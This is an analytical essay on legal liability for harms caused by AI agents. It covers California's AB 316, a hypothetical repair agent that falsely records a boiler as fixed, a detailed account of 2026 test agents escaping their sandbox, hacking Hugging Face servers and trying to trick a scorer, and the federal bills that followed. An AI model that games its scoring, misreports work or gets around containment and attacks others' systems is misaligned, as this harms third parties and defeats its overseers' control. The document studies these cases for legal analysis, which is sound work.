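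In the spring of 2025 the bill contained only the ban, without these exceptions. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce told senators that they understood the wish to stop defendants from absolving themselves by claiming that an AI acted autonomously, but they feared that judges would also exclude evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) records an amendment of 2 September on this point, and the final text protects all three kinds of evidence.

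The amendment partly defeated the bill's purpose by allowing evidence that an AI acted unforeseeably. The California Assembly's staff analysis, *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), still says the bill seeks to rule out that argument. Under the amended text, a developer can't plead that the agent acted on its own, but it can argue that no careful developer would have expected the agent to act that way, and call the same experts to prove it. The Future of Life Institute's model bills would also bar the plea that a model acted unexpectedly.

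### Child safety moved the bill

AB 316 came from people worried about harm to children, not about losing control of AI. Its author, Assemblymember Maggy Krell, wrote that AI deployed through social media was particularly harmful to young people, and its sponsors were the Children's Advocacy Institute and the Organization for Social Media Safety. When the governor signed the bill, Krell spoke of cases where "AI has coaxed children into self-harm or even suicide" (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025). Its supporters included unions, nurses, consumer lawyers and Economic Security California Action, which had sponsored SB 1047, but the official lists don't include the Future of Life Institute, Encode or the Center for AI Safety. The Assembly first passed the bill by 70 votes to 1.

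The staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection brought misalignment into the record. They described a system that Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, had trained to play a boat-racing game. The system learned to circle a harbour, hitting other boats and catching fire, because this scored more points than finishing the race. The staff also discussed AI systems that deceive people to escape oversight, and warned that courts might struggle to find a responsible human when a system does something that its owner didn't want and no designer chose. They concluded that "humans are on the hook for harms they cause."

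Safety groups therefore can't claim much credit for AB 316. But the staff who took loss of control most seriously treated it as a reason to remove an excuse, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the exoneration claim were true. The trade groups also had every opportunity to defend the autonomy plea and didn't. Instead, they fought for and won the right to argue about foreseeability. TechNet complained that the bill would create strict liability, which was wrong, because a plaintiff must still prove every part of an ordinary claim.

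### What courts have decided

Air Canada made the best-known plea that an AI acted on its own. In 2022 its chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could book a full-fare flight for his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused him the discount. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the plea and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) reproduces a BBC article reporting that Air Canada said its chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". In the ruling, those words are the tribunal's summary of what the airline's argument amounted to "in effect", and the tribunal complained that Air Canada hadn't explained why it wasn't liable for its chatbot. The case is the standard example of a company blaming its AI, but Air Canada may not have done so openly.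 The case also involved a business using a chatbot, not a developer, and the decision doesn't bind American courts.

The Senate Judiciary Committee found no example of a defendant successfully arguing that the AI acted on its own. According to the California Assembly, companies sued over AI harms have instead claimed free-speech protection, invoked Section 230 (the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post), or denied that the plaintiff had proved negligence or a defect. Baker Botts maintains that some AI developers have tried this defence, but the legislature's staff, who had reason to look for them, named none.

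The main American chatbot cases haven't resolved the question either. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports that *Garcia v. Character Technologies* settled before the court reached the merits, and that the court in the Raine family's case against OpenAI has yet to rule on duty, defect or causation.

More recently, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology anticipated this plea when it sued OpenAI under California's computer-fraud and unfair-competition laws. It insisted that the company can't avoid the consequences by claiming that "an AI did it". OpenAI responded by defending its own conduct. It pointed to the technical report it had published, its decision to slow development and a model it had held back, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026).

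### When the law asks what the defendant meant

AB 316 may be of little use where a claim depends on state of mind. A company sued for computer intrusion can plead that it didn't know what its AI agents did. This plea only denies something the plaintiff has to prove, so it doesn't rely on the AI having acted on its own. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection raised the same problem for fraud, defamation and discrimination, but did not resolve it.

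Two years earlier, Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI had advised Congress in *AI Insight Forum* to impute liability to a human or a company wherever a requirement of intent or personhood would otherwise leave no one liable (Arnold, 2023). Arnold also wanted strict liability when a model copies itself out of its developer's control, alters itself or pursues goals of its own, and called "The model did it" an untenable defence. This would cover cases that AB 316 misses. The institute took autonomous AI seriously at a time when, as Arnold conceded, existing systems hadn't shown such behaviour.

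An employer is liable for an employee's wrongs only if the employee was acting within the scope of the job. Committee staff in California also asked whether the owners of "rogue AI" would argue that their system had gone outside its duties. Dickinson Wright thinks the argument would fail, because the third Restatement of Agency classes a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, and an instrument has no duties to exceed.

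### An agent that marks a boiler as repaired

A model's unpredictability could still help its developer on the question of foreseeability. Suppose a property company uses an AI agent to handle tenants' repair requests and tells it to keep the number of open requests low. A tenant reports that her boiler keeps cutting out. No engineer is free that week, so the agent records the boiler as repaired and writes to tell her it is safe. Two days later, carbon monoxide from the boiler injures her. Nobody told the agent to lie, but it improved its score without doing the job, like the boat in Amodei's game.

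The tenant sues the developer for negligence. The developer argues that it breached no duty because it couldn't have foreseen this risk, as no agent had ever forged a safety record before. Arnold expected some courts to accept this kind of argument and decline to impose liability when an unexpected capability causes harm.

The tenant's lawyer then produces a test report that the developer published six months before the accident. The report warned that the model sometimes reports unfinished work as finished. Whether the accident was foreseeable now depends on how broadly the judge describes it. Hardly anyone could have predicted that an agent would forge a boiler record, but the developer had predicted that its agent would falsely report work as complete, and it is easy to see that such a report about a gas appliance could injure someone.

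Herbosch (2025), who teaches law at KU Leuven, supports the tenant's reading in *Liability for AI Agents*. He disputes the common view that AI's unpredictability breaks the link between a company's carelessness and the victim's injury. Like Weil, he relies on the rule that only the general type of harm must be foreseeable, and he points out that anyone who sells or uses an AI system knows it will sometimes make mistakes. He thinks scholars who see a crisis here assume that present systems have the abilities of imagined future ones.

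He is right about the legal test, but his confidence rests partly on the outdated assumption that AI systems are limited to specific tasks, which makes their possible harms easy to list. A navigation system may cause a collision, for example, and a diagnostic tool may misread a scan. He conceded that with more autonomous agents, even the kind of harm might be unpredictable. By 2026 companies were selling agents that log into accounts, write and run code, and work for hours unsupervised, and nobody can make a short list of what such an agent might damage. The tenant does not need this assumption because the developer published a warning, but a victim of a kind of misbehaviour that nobody had reported would have a harder case.

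*Architectural Negligence*, a post from Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* authors, offers that victim a bolder argument.

Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, holds that developers can barely see why their systems produce a given output and can never guarantee that the systems are safe. One post argues that if he is correct, a developer "cannot claim those failures were unpredictable", because it knew it was selling something unpredictable. A plaintiff's lawyer could then use one of the strongest statements of the control view against the company. Judges may still resist this argument, because if knowing that something might go wrong were always enough, every accident would be foreseeable and the foreseeability requirement would mean nothing.

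A published warning can also help the developer. Herbosch explains that a manufacturer can often avoid product liability by giving adequate warnings. These must reach the people who use or supervise the product, but not necessarily the person it injures. The developer could therefore argue that the property company had read the test report and still let the agent close safety requests unchecked. AB 316 allows this argument because the developer would be blaming another company, not the AI.

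Herbosch doubts that a customer's negligence would completely free the developer from liability. Tesla made a similar argument after an accident with a semi-autonomous car, but American law can hold a company liable for negligently enabling someone else's negligence. He adds that excusing developers would encourage them to design systems that expose their customers' mistakes instead of systems that do less harm.

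### Linking the carelessness to the injury

Even if the harm was foreseeable, the tenant has to prove causation. Suppose the developer skipped a training step that its competitors use. Its agent falsely closes 10 of every 1,000 requests, and with that step it would have falsely closed 4. Six out of every ten false closures are then due to the omission, so the omission more likely than not caused the false closure of her request, and she proves causation.

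If the step would have reduced the number of false closures only from 10 to 6, the probability that it would have prevented hers is 40 per cent and she loses, even though the developer's carelessness accounts for four in every ten. Herbosch acknowledges this difficulty, which arises whether or not anyone could foresee the harm. In medical cases, some courts award damages for a lost chance of recovery, which here might mean 40 per cent of her loss. He would extend such rules to AI or shift the burden of proof to the company. Under current law, he expects victims outside medicine to struggle.

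Her lawyer would do better to argue for a different precaution, that the developer should have required a person's approval before the agent could close any safety request. The agent then couldn't have closed this one on its own, so there would be no percentages to argue about.

Strict liability would remove most of these steps:

| Point in dispute | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's false record led to the injury | Tenant must prove it | Tenant must prove it |
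| The developer omitted a reasonable precaution | Tenant must prove it | Irrelevant |
| The precaution would probably have prevented the injury | Tenant must prove it | Irrelevant |
| This general type of harm was foreseeable | Tenant must prove it | Usually still required |
| The property company was careless too | Developer can argue it | Developer can usually argue it |

AB 316 applies in both columns, so the developer can't treat the agent's decision to lie as an independent cause.

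Although Herbosch thinks tort law can cope with AI, his view on the standard of liability is close to Weil's. On economic grounds, he favours strict liability for developers, except where a customer made an informed and voluntary choice to take the risk or where much of the benefit goes to the public. He suggests partly achieving this by treating inadequate training as a manufacturing defect, for which product liability is already strict. This fits a developer that trained its model on corrupted data, but it fits the boiler case badly, because a manufacturing defect is a departure from the plan and the training may have gone exactly as planned.

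### The European Union's rule

The European Union has moved further towards strict liability. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write its revised Product Liability Directive into national law. According to Humanoid Liability's *AI Legislation & Regulation Guide*, the directive expressly treats software and AI as products, and courts judging whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after release. A developer would therefore struggle to argue that it wasn't responsible for a model's later behaviour. The tenant would still have to establish a defect, but she wouldn't have to show that anyone was careless. But the directive keeps a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, which developers of poorly understood systems could try to use.

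The EU has no matching law for cases based on fault. The European Commission proposed one that would have shifted the burden of proof in some AI cases, but withdrew it in February 2025.

### Making the customer "solely responsible"

A developer can shift liability to someone else more simply by contract than by blaming its model. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest builders of AI agents has updated its commercial terms to make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

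The tenant never signed those terms, so they can't stop her from suing the developer, but they can affect how the two companies divide the damages. Suppose she wins $3 million and the jury assigns 70 per cent of the fault to the developer and 30 per cent to the property company. Without a contract between them, the developer would bear $2.1 million and the property company $900,000. If the terms also oblige the property company to reimburse the developer, it bears the whole $3 million, or as much as it can pay.

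AB 316 doesn't prevent a developer from shifting liability by contract, because the developer can do so without mentioning the agent's autonomy. SB 1047 would have voided contract clauses that shifted liability under its own rules. Arnold wanted Congress to limit such clauses more generally, arguing that powerful developers can push liability onto smaller firms that could neither have prevented the harm nor afford to pay for it.

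Some of this shifting is reasonable. The property company chose to let an agent close safety requests, and it could have had someone check them. A contract that makes it pay for that choice gives it a reason to be careful. The clause is much harder to justify for risks that only better model training could remove, since the company can't retrain the model and may not find a supplier with better terms.

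## The 2026 agent break-ins and the federal liability bills that followed

Until the summer of 2026, lawyers who argued about misaligned agents relied mostly on hypothetical cases. The break-in at Hugging Face gave them a real one, with an outside investigation and a detailed report from the company whose agents broke in.

### What the agents did

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release. According to its technical report, published in August, the company had switched off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full capabilities. The test environment was meant to keep the models off the internet. In each exercise, an agent had to find and exploit a software flaw, but some agents looked for the answers instead. They got around the controls, reasoned that Hugging Face might host the solutions,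 and broke in.

Between 10 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used an account at another company and an application on the cloud service Modal as staging points. Nobody was hurt, and OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

Two staff members of METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board. The agents found a way to cheat on every exercise within four hours, then spent days trying to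 trick the scorer into accepting it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), citing METR, says that the board's traffic exceeded 70,000 messages and files and that about 700 agents carried out the attack.

The attack was also pointless. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says most of the agents already had the correct answers but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had found them. Ninety-three per cent of the exercises the agents discussed on the board came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. The company lists persistence on seemingly impossible tasks among the causes of the incident.

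Some agents refused to take part, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical". Another described its own side's attack as "arguably unauthorized" and continued. The agents' written reasoning is close to an admission, but liability under anti-hacking law depends on what the company knew, and the company's monitors weren't reading that reasoning at the time.

### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI's technical report describes the models' actions as "unintended" and attributes them to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The company's blog post refers to dangerous actions "that no human directed". Its first announcement, OpenAI (2026), appeared on 21 July under a title about partnering with Hugging Face to address a "security incident". Khlaaf and other critics objected to such language, and a reader who saw only these phrases might agree.

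But the two August documents also record what OpenAI's staff did and failed to do. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the hacking evaluation and advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July they discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. They closed the routes they knew about and the evaluations resumed on 7 July, but the agents were back on the internet the next day.

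OpenAI had tools for monitoring its models' written reasoning but didn't run them on these evaluations. The company says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also says the incident "should never have occurred" and that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with the missed warnings, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) highlighted the company's mistakes in its headline. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. A plaintiff could cite either failure, since OpenAI both trained the models and ran the network.

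### A victim that didn't sue

More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident, according to Axios. Such a request makes evidence less likely to be lost before the states decide whether to sue under consumer-protection, privacy or computer-crime laws, but it is not an accusation. The Federal Trade Commission also has relevant powers. Aaron Rieke, who used to work there, said at the October panel Keith covered that the commission's ban on unfair or deceptive practices could apply to companies using AI.

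Hugging Face had the best claim to compensation but indicated that it wouldn't take legal action, and Nvidia agreed to buy the company in September. This is a problem for anyone who relies on lawsuits to make developers careful, because AI companies are often one another's customers, suppliers and investors and may prefer to settle quietly. The punitive damages Weil proposes would have given Hugging Face a much stronger reason to sue, since the incident is the kind of near miss he wants courts to penalise.

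The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, decided that it was important for "somebody" to sue, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's computers without permission, or caused others to, and took or used data from them. The complaint also cites California's ban on the autonomy defence.

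*OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the safety group's main argument in court, that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents." According to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*, the complaint also accuses OpenAI of intentionally weakening its safeguards and then failing to supervise the agents carefully. Khlaaf made much the same criticism of OpenAI.

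The first of LASST's two serious problems is the word "knowingly". OpenAI knew it was running agents that could hack, but LASST will have to persuade a judge that this amounts to knowingly causing a break-in that no employee ordered. The ban on the autonomy defence doesn't establish that knowledge.

The second is that nobody hacked LASST. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* quotes LASST's claim that it had to "divert resources from its normal activities" to educate regulators and the public. This claim has some legal support. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can sue under the state's unfair competition law if it spent resources responding to a practice that threatened its mission. But the ban on the autonomy defence covers AI that allegedly harmed "the plaintiff", and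 OpenAI can argue that its agents did nothing to LASST.

LASST is seeking a court order that would keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's computers and require safer development practices. Hugging Face would receive nothing if LASST won. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has also sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally. Dickinson Wright reports that the state wants to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party, and from advertising ChatGPT as safe or accurate. The complaint alleges that by late September AI developers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which their products escaped test environments, hijacked websites and got around guardrails. Florida presents these cases as evidence that OpenAI's product is "unacceptably risky". The state also wants to stop the company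 from giving ChatGPT false human attributes, a demand that echoes the critics' objection to treating software as a person.

### Hawley's hearing

On 30 September Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired a subcommittee hearing on "Rogue AI". He criticized AI executives who warned that their technology might end humanity while asking for an antitrust exemption and a role in writing the rules. He wanted to discuss how to make companies answer for their products, and was tired of "talk about the end of the world, but don't blame us", according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology.

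Senator Hawley directed the exoneration claim at the companies themselves. He said he didn't know whether AI threatens humanity and took no position on it. He argued that a company can't describe its product as potentially out of control and also refuse to pay for what it does. On that view, the warning is a reason for liability even if the person giving it is insincere.

Hawley also kept calling AI agents products. TechNet had opposed a liability bill in Rhode Island by insisting that AI was only software. Hawley's description was similarly modest, but he concluded from it that manufacturers should pay.

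Senator Josh Hawley's interest in AI liability is older than the break-ins. In 2025 he and Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, a release from Hawley's office, says the act would classify AI systems as products so that injured people could bring product liability claims. The release also mentions the two senators' work against child sexual abuse material online. Part of the federal push for liability therefore comes from a politician with a long-running quarrel with technology companies rather than from safety advocates. Hawley also has some connection to the wider alarm about AI. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that by mid-September he and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders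 for a vote on a joint AI bill.

Chris Painter, the safety expert at the hearing and now METR's president, asked instead for companies and the government to disclose more about incidents, capabilities and the effectiveness of safeguards, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026). His reasons were that agents do so much so quickly that people often can't supervise them in detail, and that companies rely on AI systems to watch other AI systems. A defence lawyer might quote the same remarks as proof that nobody could have done better.

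Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley as at odds with much of his party and the White House. Two other Republicans at the hearing, Joni Ernst and Rick Scott, emphasised competition, and Ernst said she didn't want to fall behind China. Concern about falling behind has nothing to do with whether anyone can control AI, and it is a more obvious obstacle to Hawley's plans than any belief that the AI itself was to blame.

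### Whether the word "rogue" helped OpenAI

Talk of models acting on their own did not reduce the pressure on OpenAI in the autumn of 2026. The hearing had the word "rogue" in its title but was mostly about making companies pay. LASST and Florida both treated the agents' independence as part of their complaint against OpenAI.

The description may still have had an effect. OpenAI might have faced more pressure if it had announced in July that its staff had seen warnings for weeks and kept the tests running. So far the pressure has mostly been questions and court filings, which cost a company far less than a judgment.

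The critics' best evidence is the limited scope of the outside investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July. That week includes the attack but leaves out May and June, when staff missed the early warnings. The investigators produced 91 pages, mainly on how the agents behaved and worked together. The public has to rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of what managers knew and when, which matters because a negligence case depends on the company's conduct.

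A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* criticised OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted the sort of access that federal investigators get after a plane crash, and suggested that the law should require companies to provide it after a serious enough incident.

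### The AI Agent Accountability Act

The day after Hawley's hearing, he and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced a bill aimed at AI agents that hack. It would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, in two ways.

The first concerns operators, the people and businesses that run agents. Existing law punishes someone who recklessly damages a computer only if they intentionally accessed it without authorisation. A first offence that causes at least $5,000 in losses carries up to five years in prison. The bill, as MeriTalk summarises it, would cover an operator that knowingly runs an agent that "recklessly causes" hacking damage or loss. The operator would not need to have intentionally broken into the computer.

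Hawley evidently means that the operator has to be reckless, although that summary, read literally, could mean that the agent does, in which case a jury would have to judge a program's state of mind. He wrote in a Washington Post article that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". Recklessness ordinarily means knowing about a serious risk and taking it anyway, so an office manager who switched on a well-tested scheduling agent would face little risk of liability.

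The second part would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. This is a duty of care limited to one kind of harm. SB 1047 also required reasonable care, but only from developers of very expensive models, and it mostly relied on civil penalties and damages.

Under Hawley's bill, a developer with reasonable safeguards would owe nothing, however much damage its agent did. That is not strict liability, although Krishnan describes Hawley as wanting it and Hawley's slogan, "if you break it, you pay for it," suggests it. Weil's objection to negligence therefore applies to this bill too. It has less force here than elsewhere because, although nobody knows how to train a model that can be relied on never to break into a computer, developers do know how to monitor what a model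 is doing and limit what it can reach.

The criminal side is harsher than its civil language suggests. Prosecutors usually have to prove at least recklessness before someone goes to prison, and "had reason to know" can describe a person who only failed to think. Hawley's article described a higher standard, under which prosecutors could charge companies that *know* their agents are capable of crimes and don't create reasonable safeguards. The choice between those standards will decide whether an engineer could become a criminal by overlooking a test result. Murphy said the bill would force the heads of big AI companies to develop responsibly "or face prison time".

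The federal and state attorneys general could also go to court to stop an operator or developer that committed, attempted or conspired to commit a hacking offence. They could do this even if the victim didn't want to sue, which would be useful in a case like Hugging Face's.

(Senator Mark Warner's similarly named AI AGENT Act, introduced on the day OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in, is a separate bill about consumers. He cited the incident when he presented it.)

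### How OpenAI would have fared under the bill

Congress can't punish conduct that wasn't a crime at the time, so the bill couldn't apply to what OpenAI did in July. But similar events could happen again, and OpenAI's account of the July events is unusually detailed.

OpenAI both built and ran the agents. It plainly ran them knowingly, so the argument over the operator offence would be about recklessness. A prosecutor would emphasise 7 July, when the company restarted hacking tests two days after finding that agents had taken over one of its own services. OpenAI would answer that it had fixed the flaws it knew about, had tested the environment, and couldn't have known about flaws nobody had discovered. It would add that the leaders handling the July alert didn't understand the significance of the message board another team had seen in May. American courts disagree about whether a company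 "knows" everything its employees collectively know, and the answer could decide this case.

OpenAI would find the developer's duty much harder to avoid, because it was measuring how well its agents hacked and so had every reason to know that they could. The remaining question is whether its safeguards were reasonable.

OpenAI has a partial defence for removing the model's refusals. A developer can't measure how dangerous a model is if the model refuses to attempt dangerous tasks, and a law that punished companies for removing refusals during a test would discourage the testing that safety advocates have demanded for years. But this defence covers only safeguards that would distort the result, and reading an agent's written reasoning doesn't make the agent worse at hacking. OpenAI already monitored this reasoning in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, so it would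 have trouble explaining why it didn't do the same in a test where agents were supposed to attack systems.

Switching off the monitors can help OpenAI under a law that bases liability on what the company knew, because nobody there read the message in which an agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized". The missing monitors become evidence against the company if liability depends instead on what it had reason to know and whether its safeguards were reasonable.

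The bill would not help the tenant with the faulty boiler, because the agent that falsified her repair record didn't hack anything. It would cover the office agent that deleted $600 million of other companies' records, and the developer's liability would again depend on its safeguards.

### Representative Trahan's CLAIM Act

On 7 October Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a draft bill called the CLAIM Act. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, says it would clarify when developers are liable for harm by their agents and make it easier for third parties to sue them. Grande (2026), in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee presented her own framework for "catastrophic" AI risks the same day. Trahan's draft concerns compensation, so it complements Hawley's bill,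 which relies heavily on prosecutors and attorneys general.

Third parties need the help most. A hospital that licenses an agent can negotiate a contract and test the agent before giving it passwords, but Hugging Face never chose to deal with OpenAI's test agents. If it sued for negligence today, it might first have to persuade a judge that OpenAI owed it a duty to prevent purely financial loss.

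The CLAIM Act's effect depends on what it requires victims to prove. If they no longer had to prove carelessness, OpenAI's report would almost settle liability, because the company admits in it that its agents carried out the break-in. If the Act kept that requirement but made the developer's duty clear, Hugging Face would still have a good case based on the missed alerts and absent monitors. Whether carelessness must be proved would matter more to the victim of a developer that published nothing.

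A rule about third parties would not make Hugging Face sue a company it does business with, but others might be more willing to sue. According to Dickinson Wright, OpenAI has notified what it calls "dozens of third parties" about unauthorised activity by its agents.

Most third parties harmed by agents may have lost too little to justify a lawsuit. Axios reports an Australian case in which a user asked an agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. The person who lost the place is the sort of third party Trahan has in mind, but the loss is too small to attract a lawyer. In such cases, letting an attorney general sue over a pattern of incidents, as Hawley and Murphy propose, would do more good than a right to damages.

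### The administration says existing law is enough

The Trump administration also says it wants AI companies to be liable. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, favour holding developers financially responsible under existing law, which they think would work better than new rules. Trump has rejected new safeguards but said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand.

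He had already told the department, in a June executive order, to prioritise cases against bad actors who use AI agents for nefarious purposes, according to Baker McKenzie's *Legal accountability for AI agents* (2026). That instruction fits a criminal who sends an agent to rob a bank, but it fits the attack on Hugging Face badly, since OpenAI had no nefarious purpose and did not wish to harm the company the agents attacked.

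On 29 September the administration and leading AI companies signed an accord of voluntary safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding". Blumenthal replied at the next day's hearing that companies could simply stop being morally bound. By 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the administration sounded tougher. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force warned that companies must report incidents immediately and remedy "any and all harm". It said it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" but didn't specify the consequences.

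This position does not excuse a company on the grounds that its model acted alone, but existing law may not be able to deliver what the administration promises. Legal experts told Eastland that cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak, and that few precedents establish who pays for harm caused by a rogue agent or how careful a developer must be. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said it was unsettled whether AI companies have any duty to secure their models against contributing to harm.

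The clearest gap is in computer-crime law. Victims can sue under the federal Act if they lost at least $5,000, as Dickinson Wright notes, but they must still prove that the access was intentional. Negligence and product liability claims don't require proof of intent. Ryan Clarkson, whose law firm has sued several AI companies, told Axios that consumer-protection and product liability law can address much of the problem. He may be right about ordinary consumer injuries, where his firm's clients have clear losses. The panel that Keith covered was less confident about attacks on critical infrastructure, where the damage may extend far beyond the people who can sue.

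Bessent and Sacks could support the Hawley–Murphy bill without contradicting themselves, since it would mostly adapt an old anti-hacking law to AI agents. If the administration opposes the bill and continues to rely on liability, it will be relying on the existing law, under which a developer can argue in its defense that it never meant to hack anyone.

### Where the bills and lawsuits stood

*AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported on 1 October that Hawley and Murphy had introduced their bill, but MeriTalk and Dickinson Wright reported only that they had announced it. On 9 November, Dickinson Wright was still discussing what would happen "if it passes", and OpenAI was still fighting the LASST suit. Trahan had presented the CLAIM Act as a draft. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't become law when the current Congress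 ends on 3 January 2027.

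## Experiments on whether describing AI as autonomous shifts blame

Researchers have tested whether people blame an AI's maker less when the AI is described as autonomous. They gave people short stories about an AI system and asked who was responsible for what it did.

People fairly consistently blame an AI more when it is described as autonomous. Whether they blame the company less as a result depends on who else appears in the story and how researchers ask the question.

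### A portrait by a tool or by an artist

In October 2018 Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait made with a machine-learning system, for $432,500. A Paris collective called Obvious had selected and printed the image, apparently using code adapted from the work of a 19-year-old programmer, who received none of the money. Christie's promoted the portrait as "not the product of a human mind". Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) used the case in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* to study how descriptions of an AI affect credit and responsibility.

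The main experiment had roughly 320 online participants, judging from the published statistics. Some read about an AI that a human artist used as a tool, and others read about an AI artist that acted on its own. The art either sold at a prestigious auction or violated copyright law and led to a fine. Participants then rated the responsibility of the AI and of several people, including the technologist who wrote the learning algorithm and the artist who trained it.

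Calling the AI an agent raised its own responsibility and lowered the artist's, but it also raised the technologist's. Each shift was about 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, by calculation from the test statistics, which is fairly small. The pattern was the same for fines and awards. (The paper prints a probability of 0.0004 for the AI result, though the test statistic implies something nearer 0.005. The result still passes the usual test.)

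The technologist in this story most resembles an AI developer, and the artist is more like a customer. If the same pattern held for companies, describing a model as an agent would shift blame toward its maker and away from the businesses that use it. But the story didn't involve a company. The two versions also differed in both how independently the AI behaved and how human it sounded, so Epstein and colleagues couldn't tell which difference caused the shifts.

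### An AI named Tony

In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) did ask about the company. The data come from early 2022, before most people had talked to a chatbot that could hold a conversation.

In the first of three studies, 180 people read stories based on real incidents, such as a photo app that labelled a man's Black friends as gorillas. They divided responsibility among four parties, on average giving 40 per cent to the programmer, 35 to the company, 17 to the government and 8 to the AI. Participants also rated how much of a mind they saw in the AI on a seven-point scale, and each extra point was associated with about 4 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and 3 fewer for the company. This is only a correlation, and people who already sympathise with companies may be more inclined to see a mind in the software.

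Joo then varied the AI's description in a study of 163 people. The AI had either put high-status staff first in the queue for COVID-19 vaccines or censored important news. About half the descriptions presented it as a tall 30-year-old man called Tay who liked hiking and *Star Wars* and had a dog. This time participants rated each party's fault separately from 1 to 7. The biography raised the AI's score from 2.4 to 3.0. The company's score also rose, from 5.6 to 6.0, and the programmer's rose similarly, but both of those increases could be due to chance.

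In a third study, 101 people again divided 100 per cent of the blame, this time after reading about an AI that had repeatedly shown a three-year-old a violent cartoon. One group read that the AI was an ordinary algorithm, while the other read that it was "Tony", who could make intentional decisions and liked playing the guitar.

| Share of responsibility | Ordinary algorithm | "Tony" |
|---|---|---|
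| The AI | 5.8% | 10.2% |
| The company | 29.5% | 23.2% |
| The company's AI management team | 31.0% | 30.1% |
| The programmer | 22.5% | 25.4% |
| The government | 11.2% | 11.1% |

The 6-point drop in the company's share of blame is the best experimental evidence here for the critics, but it is fragile. Joo tested only for a drop, and the result was barely significant. A test for a change in either direction would have missed the usual threshold. An AI described as a guitar-playing hobbyist also isn't much like the "rogue agent" of a press release, which seems menacing because of what it did.

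### Does the blame move, or is there more of it?

Joo found that blame shifted from the company to the AI only when participants had to divide a fixed total, and urges caution for that reason. When shares must add up to 100, any points given to the AI have to be taken from someone else, whereas separate ratings allow the total to grow.

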